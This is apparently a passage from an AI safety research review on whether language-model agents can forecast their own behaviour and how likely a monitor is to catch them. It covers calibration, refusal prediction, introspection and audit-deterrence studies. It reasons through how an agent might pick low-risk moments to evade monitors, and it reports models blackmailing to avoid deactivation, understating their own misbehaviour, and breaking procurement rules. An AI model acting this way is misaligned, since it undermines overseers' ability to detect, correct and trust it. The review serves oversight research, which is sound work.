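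Forecasts of running time show the same problem. In a preliminary experiment in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted how long they would take to rebuild a program from scratch. Both guessed roughly an hour and a half for most programs. On average, Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5. Opus 4.8 was close largely because its usual running time happened to match the guess both models made. In the main experiments, which used Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, forecasts were also mostly too long.

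A model can get a good AUROC just by telling easy tasks from hard ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured this separately from the ability to tell which attempts at the same task will succeed. A small agent doing household chores in a text-based simulation had an AUROC of 0.825 between tasks in the first few steps, but only 0.606 between attempts at the same task. Similarly, a model might know that deleting branches is riskier than installing a package, but not know which of two ways of deleting them a monitor would allow.

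### Open conjectures

A forecaster can be very poor at estimating probabilities and still be useful for choosing between options. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in research mathematics. The researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. The same model family then spent about three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

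The model's forecast probability of success averaged 0.617, which implies solving about 54 of the 87 problems. It solved nine, or about 10%, all with computer-checked proofs.

| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

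The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time or the roughly 0.09 from forecasting 10% every time. But the forecasts ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714 compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). Someone with these records could learn to treat a forecast between 80% and 89% as roughly a one-in-three chance of success, and would do well to start with the problems the model rated highest.

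A typical mistake was to treat a promising reduction as nearly a proof. The model gave itself an 85% chance of success on a problem it had reduced to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities, but it couldn't prove those conditions. An agent planning to get something past a monitor could make the same mistake by finding one reason the monitor would miss an action and overlooking other ways the monitor might detect it.

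The ranking result is weaker than its AUROC of 0.714 suggests. Five of the nine solved problems belong to two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues kept related problems together in the analysis, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from about 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also didn't show that the model put equal effort into every problem. If it worked harder on those it had rated highly, its forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling.

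It is also hard to know how far the results generalise, because the model chose the problems itself. It listed none that it rated below 50%, so the experiment can't show whether it recognises hopeless problems, and its ranking might look better on a wider range. Choosing problems this way probably made the overconfidence look worse. If the model's estimates are noisy, a list of its highest ones will tend to include the problems it has most overrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still solve 60% of the problems it rated at 60%, however it picked them.

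This kind of selection is realistic for detection, because an agent looking for a safe moment to misbehave would also pick the opportunities that looked safest to it. It would tend to pick ones whose risk it had underestimated, so the monitor would catch it more often than it expected. If its ranking were better than chance, the monitor would still catch it less often than it would catch an agent that picked at random.

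### Predicting refusals

Refusal is closer to a monitor's flag than success is, because refusing and flagging are both decisions about whether something is safe to allow. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might use roughly the same threshold. But the model makes the refusal decision itself, so predicting a refusal doesn't require knowing anything about another party.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested whether models can predict their own refusals, using 300 requests on ten sensitive topics. The requests ranged from plainly innocent to plainly harmful, and each had two paraphrases. A model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh session, and a classifier recorded whether it refused.

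Gondil analysed the predictions using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general leaning towards one answer. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which the model wrongly predicted a refusal. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

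where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a model with 95% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of about 3.3. A second number, the criterion, measures the leaning. It is −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and a negative value means that the model predicts refusal too readily.

| Model | d′ | Accuracy, all requests | Accuracy, requests it usually answers | Accuracy, requests it usually refuses | Accuracy at top confidence |
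|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 76.3% |

"Usually" here covers requests that the model refused 20–40% or 60–80% of the time, and excludes those it almost always answered or refused. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, the d′ values correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.96 to 0.99. These are far higher than what Kaddour and colleagues found for coding, partly because the set includes many requests at the extremes, where the outcome is obvious.

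Llama 3.1 405B distinguished requests it would refuse from requests it would answer about as well as the Claude models did. But it was biased toward predicting refusal (its criterion was −0.86), so it often predicted refusals that didn't happen. Its most confident predictions were also slightly less accurate than its predictions overall.

Gondil reports that predictions were generally least accurate on weapons (85.6% to 91.9%), perhaps because questions about history or chemistry overlap with dangerous ones. GPT-5.2 was even less accurate on hate speech (82.2%), where the Claude models' predictions were almost perfect.

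Forecasts failed mainly on requests where a model refused some versions and answered others. Each request had three versions, so a model that refused one could score 67% by always predicting that it would answer. On the requests in the two middle columns, GPT-5.2 and Llama did little or no better than this, and the Claude models scored about ten points higher. Most errors came on requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful" rather than "borderline" ones, which the models almost always answered. Sonnet 4 got 20.7% of its predictions wrong on the likely harmful requests. Across all requests, it predicted 60 refusals that did not happen and failed to predict only 3 that did. Errors did not reliably come with low confidence, since GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence level.

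Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused about half the time, and concluded that models are rarely undecided. This conclusion is doubtful because the experiment used only three versions of each request. A model could refuse none, a third, two-thirds or all of them, so hardly any request could have had a refusal rate near half.

The results depended heavily on what counted as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline part of a request and help with the rest, and Gondil's main analysis counted these partial refusals as refusals. Rescoring the same predictions and responses with only full refusals counted lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 88.9% to 56.8% but hardly changed Llama's, because Llama rarely refuses in part. A model's forecast of whether a monitor will catch its output can go wrong in the same way if the model misjudges how strict the monitor is.

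### Whether models act on the confidence they state

A forecast affects risk only if something acts on it. Barkan and colleagues used the job offers to check whether models act on their own forecasts. They grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far and found, for each group, the cutoff in stated probability that best separated accepted jobs from declined ones. Nearly all decisions fit these cutoffs, with jobs above them accepted and jobs below them declined. They concluded that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, and that the models made poor choices because those probabilities were too high.

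A model that cared only about average profit would use a cutoff of 50% when it stood to win or lose $1. The models' cutoffs were higher, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. A cutoff of 70% would mean that losing a dollar matters 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as gaining one. The researchers also calculated a utility function for each model and found that it always rose with profit, as rationality requires. This result adds little, because their equation gives a rising function for any cutoffs between 0 and 100%.

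Models may also discount their own stated probabilities when they make decisions. Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer jobs while its stated chances of success fell only slightly. Risk aversion could explain this, but the model could also have learned that its estimates are too high. If the model has learned this, tests that measure only stated probabilities will underestimate how well it can choose.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, exam questions and told them they would gain 1 point for a correct answer, get 0 for abstaining, and lose λ points for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering is the better choice only when the chance of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when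 it is 100. The models answered almost every question at penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, they made the best choice for their own stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time.

These results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes fixed and looked for a consistent cutoff at any level. Wang and colleagues changed the stakes and checked whether the cutoff moved to the right place. A model that always acts above 70% and never below it would look rational in the first study, but it would do badly in the second if it kept that cutoff when the penalty rose to 10.

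The prompts also encouraged opposite behavior. Barkan and colleagues urged models to turn down jobs they weren't confident about, and required them to state a probability immediately before answering yes or no, which made it easy to give a decision that matched the probability. Wang and colleagues mentioned abstaining in the scoring rule but then asked for the model's best answer. Adding an instruction to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

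Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured how the reply format affects abstention in twelve versions of small open models. When the required chance of being right was 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required chance from 50% to 90% had almost no effect. Moon also told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked only whether to give it, so they didn't have to estimate anything. Even then, they scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Larger models may do better. Moon cites an earlier study in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at high thresholds they would have scored better by always abstaining.

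*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that confidence can influence what a model does. The researchers measured four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, then offered that option in a separate session. The earlier confidence predicted which questions the models would decline. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also altered the internal activations associated with confidence. The model abstained less when they raised these activations and more when they lowered them. Here too, the prompt encouraged caution by telling models that it was better to be safe than sorry.

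Models can therefore use their confidence to choose between options, but they adjust to the stakes much less reliably. In the threshold rule for misbehaviour, the stakes include L, what agents lose if the monitor catches them. If agents respond to L as Wang and colleagues' models responded to the penalty, a developer may deter them little more by announcing harsher consequences. They could still favour the actions they think a monitor is least likely to flag.

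A person or program can also apply the cutoff for the model. When Wang and colleagues discarded answers whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty, all ten models scored higher. But on the hardest questions with high penalties, none of the ten scored better than a model that always abstained, because even their most confident answers were wrong too often. On an easier set of science questions, nine of the ten scored better than a model that always abstained, averaged over all penalties.

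## Experiments on whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

If the deploying agent predicts a 30% chance that it will skip a failed check, it might base that estimate on something it can detect about itself or on what it learned in training about how AI agents usually behave. Gondil's refusal experiment couldn't distinguish between these because no second model predicted the same refusals. Researchers use the term "privileged access" for information a model has about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks.

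If the agent's forecasts rest on general knowledge, a developer can get much the same forecasts from another model given the same information, then strengthen the monitor wherever the agent would expect to go unnoticed. If they rest on privileged access, the agent may find opportunities to evade the monitor that the developer's model would overlook.

A model can be right about itself without knowing itself better than an outsider does. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that, after writing a sentence, could correctly report its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its outputs are. But a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature equally well. The experiments below therefore mostly compare a model with an outsider.

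### Training a model to predict itself

Much of this research builds on or disputes an experiment in *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), who asked models about responses the models had not yet given. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". They then gave the model the list in a separate session and checked its prediction. The model had to predict without a chain of thought, so it couldn't write out the response first.

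Before fine-tuning (further training), the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such questions, with answers taken from its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on kinds of task absent from the training. If only the examples mattered, the two should have predicted the first model's behaviour about equally well.

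| Model being predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More data didn't close the gap: GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

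The model's self-predictions also shifted when its behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its responses to other prompts. Where its response had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although its training included no questions about its new behaviour.

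*Looking Inward* (2024), a preprint by Binder and colleagues, reports that models' ability to predict their own behaviour was narrow. Models couldn't predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict themselves by self-simulation, in which the model internally works out the response it would give and then reads off the property in question. A model can't work out a whole story this way before writing any of it, and an agent's job is usually much longer than a story. Models also did no better than an outsider at predicting whether hints or pushback from a user would sway their answers. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour on this task with 74.5% accuracy, compared with a 50% baseline.

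### Other explanations for the advantage

A model might predict itself well simply because its guesses resemble its own behaviour more than they resemble another model's. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. They measured a model's preference directly, as the difference between the log probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, and also by asking it which sentence is better. If models have privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model.

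The 21 open models in the study included pairs that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Across all pairs, the more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. After accounting for similarity, Song and colleagues found that a model had no additional advantage in predicting itself. They found the same for predicting the next word.

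This weakens Binder and colleagues' result but doesn't refute it. Their outside models came from different families than the models they predicted, so this lower similarity could explain part of the gap. But Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before that training.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to read their own activations. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a pattern in a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but a simple linear classifier did as well or better using only the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the model processes the sentence. In a variant, Singh and colleagues scrambled the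 data that defined the groups so that the groups no longer corresponded to any meaning in the sentences. The model then did little better than if it had always chosen the larger group.

They found the same problem in an experiment on conflicts between what a model remembers and what its prompt claims, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to rate the strength of one of their competing "beliefs" on a three-level scale, and were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" were right 50% to 57% of the time.

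Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, but argue that it would fall short of introspection in a strong sense, which requires the model to represent facts about its own internal states. This dispute matters little for detection, because an agent that predicts its next command by simulating it can use the prediction whether or not the process counts as introspection.

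Binder and colleagues compared each model's predictions about itself with a different model's predictions about it. A developer also has the agent's own weights, and can run a copy in the same situation a hundred times to see what it does. Privileged access in their sense therefore gives an agent an advantage over other models, but not necessarily over its developer.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Training improved the models' predictions, even on prompts from a source not used in training, but the researchers don't claim that the models relied on privileged access.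 *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports evidence of privileged access. A model's explanation of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. Those other models saw its inputs and outputs but weren't trained on its behaviour, which may be why their explanations helped less.

### Predicting tendencies across situations

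An agent that forecasts detection at the start of a job needs to know how it tends to behave, rather than how it would respond to one prompt. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the most thorough test of this. Its nine evaluations cover demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to users, choosing wrong answers for extra points, using forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's policies, handing customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. It compares fifteen prediction methods on twelve model entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning off and with low reasoning.

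Each evaluation has several conditions. In the evaluation of giving in to users, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. A method predicts the rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often, even if all its estimates are too low. The table shows correlations averaged over all evaluations and models.

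| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When models saw only a description rather than the exact questions, their statements about themselves were almost useless for predicting their behaviour. Seeing the exact questions helped considerably, but models then predicted their own behaviour just as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when asked about themselves. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did.

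The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour better than asking any model did, with a correlation of 0.53. Models largely find the same situations difficult or tempting, so a developer can learn a lot about a new model by measuring older ones.

### What the controls rule out

Asking the model about AI agents in general, instead of about itself, tests whether its predictions use anything specific to it. If they did, the general question should have produced worse predictions. Its predictions were 0.03 better with the general question, with a 95% interval from 0.10 better to 0.03 worse. This rules out a large benefit from asking the model about itself, but not a small one.

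The comparison with other models' answers is less clear-cut, because averaging several answers cancels out some of their individual errors. So Blandfort and Pawar also compared models one at a time, scoring each model's predictions against every model's behaviour. If the predictions drew on self-knowledge, they should have matched the predicting model's own behaviour more closely than that of other models. They correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of others.

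In another control, models saw their own measured rates on some conditions and predicted their remaining rates with a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, scored 0.28 with the same record. Sonnet 4 might just have been better at reading records, so the researchers also had six models read both their own record and each other's. On average, the models predicted no better from their own record (0.24) than from another model's (0.25), so the useful information was in the record and any reader could use it.

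Blandfort and Pawar also checked several other possible explanations for the weak self-predictions.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The measured rates were too noisy to predict | Estimate the highest correlation that noise allows, and drop the noisiest cases | Even with the exact questions, models typically reached only 27% of that maximum |
| The models answered at random | Ask repeatedly and compare the answers | Answers were stable, with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95 |
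| The models pictured the wrong situations | Show them the exact test questions | The correlation rose, but only to 0.24 |
| The models concealed embarrassing behaviour | Ask only how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, so that they never admit to a particular one | The correlation was 0.00 |
| The word "you" made models think of themselves even in the general question | Describe everything in the third person | Correlations were 0.37 for the question about the model and 0.38 for the general one |
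| The researchers chose flattering prompts or analyses | Choose the methods and state the expected results before scoring the final test data | Nine of thirteen expected results held, one held partly, and three did not |

The results could still be uninformative if models all behaved alike, since there would then be nothing specific to know. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the predictable variation in a model's behaviour is its own:

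model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for instance, the share is about 56%. It was only about 4% for factual knowledge, so the lack of self-knowledge there means little. But it was about 97% for breaking airline policies. There was plenty for a model to know about itself on that evaluation, yet its predictions had a correlation of only 0.11 with its behaviour.

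The airline evaluation also resembles an agent's work most closely, but it is weak evidence on its own. Its final test had only seven conditions, and models saw only the beginning of each conversation. A model could know its own tendencies and still fail to foresee what a simulated customer would say.

One result was a small sign of model-specific information. After accounting for the other models' average behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated with its own behaviour at 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). Blandfort and Pawar point out that this could also come from reading the questions carefully in a way the average doesn't capture, so it is not proof of self-knowledge.

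### A bias towards flattering answers

Asking a model about itself consistently made its answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models that saw only a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. Models gave higher rates for themselves on factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, so the effect isn't a general tendency to give low numbers.

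On the evaluation of forbidden tools, models understated their measured rates by an average of 42 points, and many answered zero for every condition. Explaining exactly what the test measured sometimes made the understatement worse. When the description made clear that "reward hacking" meant choosing a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for its own rate fell from 75% to zero.

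The wording of the replies suggests this is because a model asked what it would do tends to state a policy ("I would not"), whereas a model asked about AI agents in general estimates how often something happens. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question when a developer can't measure behaviour directly, since it is about as accurate and less biased.

This bias would also affect a detection forecast made before a task. In the earlier example, an agent with a 30% chance of skipping the check had about a 28% chance of being flagged. If the agent estimated its chance of skipping at 15%, its forecast would fall to about 15%, even if it understood the monitor perfectly. It would look overconfident about evading the monitor because it had overestimated its own good behaviour. This error should largely disappear if the agent makes its forecast after writing the command.

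### Larger models and further training

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear sign that self-knowledge improves with scale. On the four evaluations usable for this comparison, the correlation between self-description and behaviour was 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller ones (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a moderate improvement is still possible. When frontier models did predict their own behaviour better, they also better predicted the behaviour of AI agents in general and of other models.

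Training can improve self-prediction, but the improvement is narrow in scope. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting its response to a single prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its descriptions of its general tendencies and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Results for three other models were similar.

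They also tried training models directly on their own measured rates, but the training changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. For example, after training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its behaviour before training and 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards, so it had partly learned to predict its old behaviour. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but each round might change the behaviour further. The gains also didn't spread consistently to other kinds of behaviour.

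### Evidence that models can notice their own states

Other experiments suggest that models do have some access to their internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested this with a method called concept injection. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model. He then added that pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected "thought". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was injected at the best strength and layer. They could report the injection before writing anything that would have revealed the concept.

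In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a reply so that Opus 4.1 appeared to have written it. When asked, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have compared the word with its earlier internal state, which an outsider reading the conversation couldn't do.

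A simpler possible explanation for the injection results is that the models detected only that something was unusual, without recognising the contents of their own thoughts. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they altered only the prompt, for instance by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these changes as injected thoughts. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish altered prompts from injected thoughts.

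Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reached a similar view in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* after injecting 821 concepts into two very large open models. Qwen3 235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on where in the network they were made, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 trials without one. But at many places in the network, injections made the model just as likely to say that *another* model had been injected, so Lederman and Mahowald rely on results from the places where this happened less.

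*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict their own behaviour without special training. The tasks include predicting a particular word in the model's own response, recognising which of several similar prompts produced a response, and guessing a secret word from clues the model wrote itself. A model generally did better on tasks about its own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021).

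In another of their tasks, a model predicts how it will resolve an ethical dilemma after careful reasoning, and then reasons it through. The researchers compared both the prediction and the model's immediate answer with its reasoned choices, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a model chooses option A 80% of the time after reasoning, a prediction of 75% has a divergence of about 0.007, while an immediate answer of 60% has one of about 0.09. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. This is the most relevant result for agents because it suggests that a model can predict a decision before reasoning it through.

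However, Naphade and colleagues did not train their outsiders on the target's behaviour, whereas Binder and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of examples of it. Each model in Naphade and colleagues' study may have assumed that the target would respond as it would itself, which gives the right answer only when the model is its own target. The dilemma prompt also mentions careful reasoning, which may have led the model to consider the dilemma more carefully straight away and could explain that result. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of a smaller model gives this explanation some support, because that model's attention was spread more widely over the text when it was predicting its choice than when it was answering immediately.

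### Noticing a state and forecasting behaviour

The positive and negative results mostly concern different abilities. An injected concept is present in the model's activations when the researcher asks about it. If the self-simulation account is right, a short response is also partly available inside the model before it writes anything. But how often a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations depends on what it would do in many separate situations, so it isn't present in the same way.

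Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis for why training improved predictions about single responses but not about general tendencies. For single responses, training only has to connect the model's answer to information it already computes. The model may not compute such information about its general tendencies, in which case it can only memorise which kinds of situation go with which rates. They didn't examine activations, so they can't say whether the information is absent or the models fail to report it. A probe that could forecast a model's rates from its activations would help to settle this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

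How much better an agent predicts itself than an outsider does depends largely on when it makes the forecast. Self-prediction works best when the agent is about to write a short command. At the start of a long job, the agent would need to know how it tends to behave when repairs fail, and the evidence suggests it knows little more about that than an outsider does.

### Consequences for detection forecasts

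Privileged access can help only with the part of a detection forecast that concerns the agent itself. Blandfort and Pawar make a similar point about factual knowledge. Whether an answer is correct depends on the answer key, which a model can't discover by looking inward. Similarly, an agent can't learn how strict a monitor is by looking inward. The developer has the advantage here because it can run the monitor on any command. A possible exception is a monitor built on the same model as the agent, since the agent would partly be predicting itself when it predicted the monitor's verdict. None of these experiments tested this case.

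To anticipate an agent's actions, a developer needs to know what the agent expects a monitor to catch, which may differ from what the monitor would catch. On the evaluation of demographic bias, small models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other but only 0.35 with their own behaviour. If models' forecasts of detection are also similar to each other, a developer could ask several other models which actions they would expect a monitor to miss and check those first, because the agent under test might make many of the same mistakes.

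But forecasts can be dangerous even if they aren't specific to a model. In the earlier example with 100 opportunities, an agent benefited once it could correctly sort about 71% of them into low-risk and high-risk, whatever the source of its knowledge. General knowledge of how AI assistants behave could be especially useful against a monitor that is itself an AI assistant. Lacking privileged access makes an agent easier to anticipate, but it doesn't make it worse at finding gaps in a monitor.

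A scheming model could also know more about itself than it reports. Blandfort and Pawar's list test makes it less likely that ordinary embarrassment explains their results, but they acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting. Their controls also couldn't detect evaluation awareness. Several frontier models never misbehaved on some of the agent evaluations, which left no misbehaviour to predict, and they may have behaved well because they recognised the tests.

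A developer who distrusts a model's self-reports can run a copy of the model instead, but this works less well when the exact situation isn't available in advance. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write scenarios from a description of each situation, then measured how the model under test behaved in them. Across all nine evaluations, its behaviour in these scenarios had a correlation of only 0.14 with its behaviour in the real tests. The correlation was 0.56 on the evaluation that included blackmail, but it surprisingly fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer saw the original prompts. The writer copied their format, including the email inbox, but usually failed to recreate the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

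## Experiments that change what a model believes about monitoring

A model can't discover how strict a monitor is through introspection, so its beliefs about the monitor have to come from its training or its environment. Researchers can control the environment, so they give a model the same task many times, vary only what it reads about monitoring or testing, and compare what it does.

Suppose the deploying agent skips the failed check in 30% of runs when told in its instructions that a reviewer reads 5% of its commands, but in only 10% of runs when told 95%. The job is otherwise identical, so the difference of 20 percentage points must come from the changed number, unless it is due to chance. This result would be good evidence that the agent's beliefs about detection guide its actions, but poor evidence that it could forecast detection accurately, because the researcher supplied the number.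 In ordinary use, an agent would usually have to work out its monitor's catch rate for itself.

The added text can also affect behaviour without changing the forecast. An agent that reads about reviews might conclude that its employer cares a lot about the rule, or suspect that the whole job is a test. Unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the agent ignores the risk of detection either, because it may not have believed the text.

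### A stated chance of an audit

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the stated probability of an audit. An AI agent faces deactivation and can blackmail the person who decides on it. Lynch and colleagues had reported in 2025 that leading models sometimes do this. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, put the probability of an audit at 0, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. The experiment tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour declined, with reductions of 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning contained more discussion of the probability.

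Even the lowest setting stated a probability, 0%, so a model that reacted only to the mention of audits would have behaved the same there as at 95%.

Under the threshold rule, an agent misbehaves only if its forecast is below G / (G + L), so its blackmail rate would drop suddenly rather than decline gradually as the probability rises. An agent with a threshold of 1/3 would blackmail every time at 0, 5% and 10%, and never at 50% or 95%. But a gradual decline can still fit the rule if the threshold varies between runs, as it might when a model reasons differently each time. The blackmail rate at each probability is then the share of runs in which the threshold is above that probability. Suppose a model blackmails in 80% of runs at a probability of 0 and in 40% at 95%. In half of the runs in which it would blackmail at 0, its threshold must be above 95%, so its loss from getting caught must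 be less than a nineteenth of the gain it hopes for.

Such a small penalty for getting caught is plausible here, because the agent expects to be deactivated anyway. The rule less easily explains why the agent ever holds back. If an audit can't make things worse for it, L is zero, and even a 95% chance of detection shouldn't deter it. The models may see some other harm in getting caught. Or they may read a high audit rate as a sign of how strongly the company disapproves, in which case the rate changed their behaviour without their using it to predict whether they would be caught.

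A model also needs more than a stated audit rate to predict detection. If auditors review half of all runs and recognise blackmail in 80% of the reviewed runs that contain it, blackmail has a 40% chance of being detected. The prompt gives only the audit rate, so the model has to guess how often auditors would recognise blackmail.

Stating who would suffer had much less effect than stating a probability. Some prompts named a harm to others, such as layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other copies of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these harms, but their rate of misbehaviour didn't change consistently. These prompts don't test how the models would respond to a larger loss of their own. In Wang and colleagues' exam experiment, the penalty applied to the model's own score, and the models still responded weakly.

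### Penalties and sanctions that fail to deter

Information about enforcement can also make models less compliant, as it did in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues. The twelve models had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges, and a regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so violating the regulation saved $2,400. Some prompts included one of three descriptions of enforcement. The last column shows the result of applying the threshold rule to these prices.

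| Audit | Fine | Breaking the rule saves money if the chance of a fine is below |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | $2,400 | 100% |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | 50% |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | 33% |

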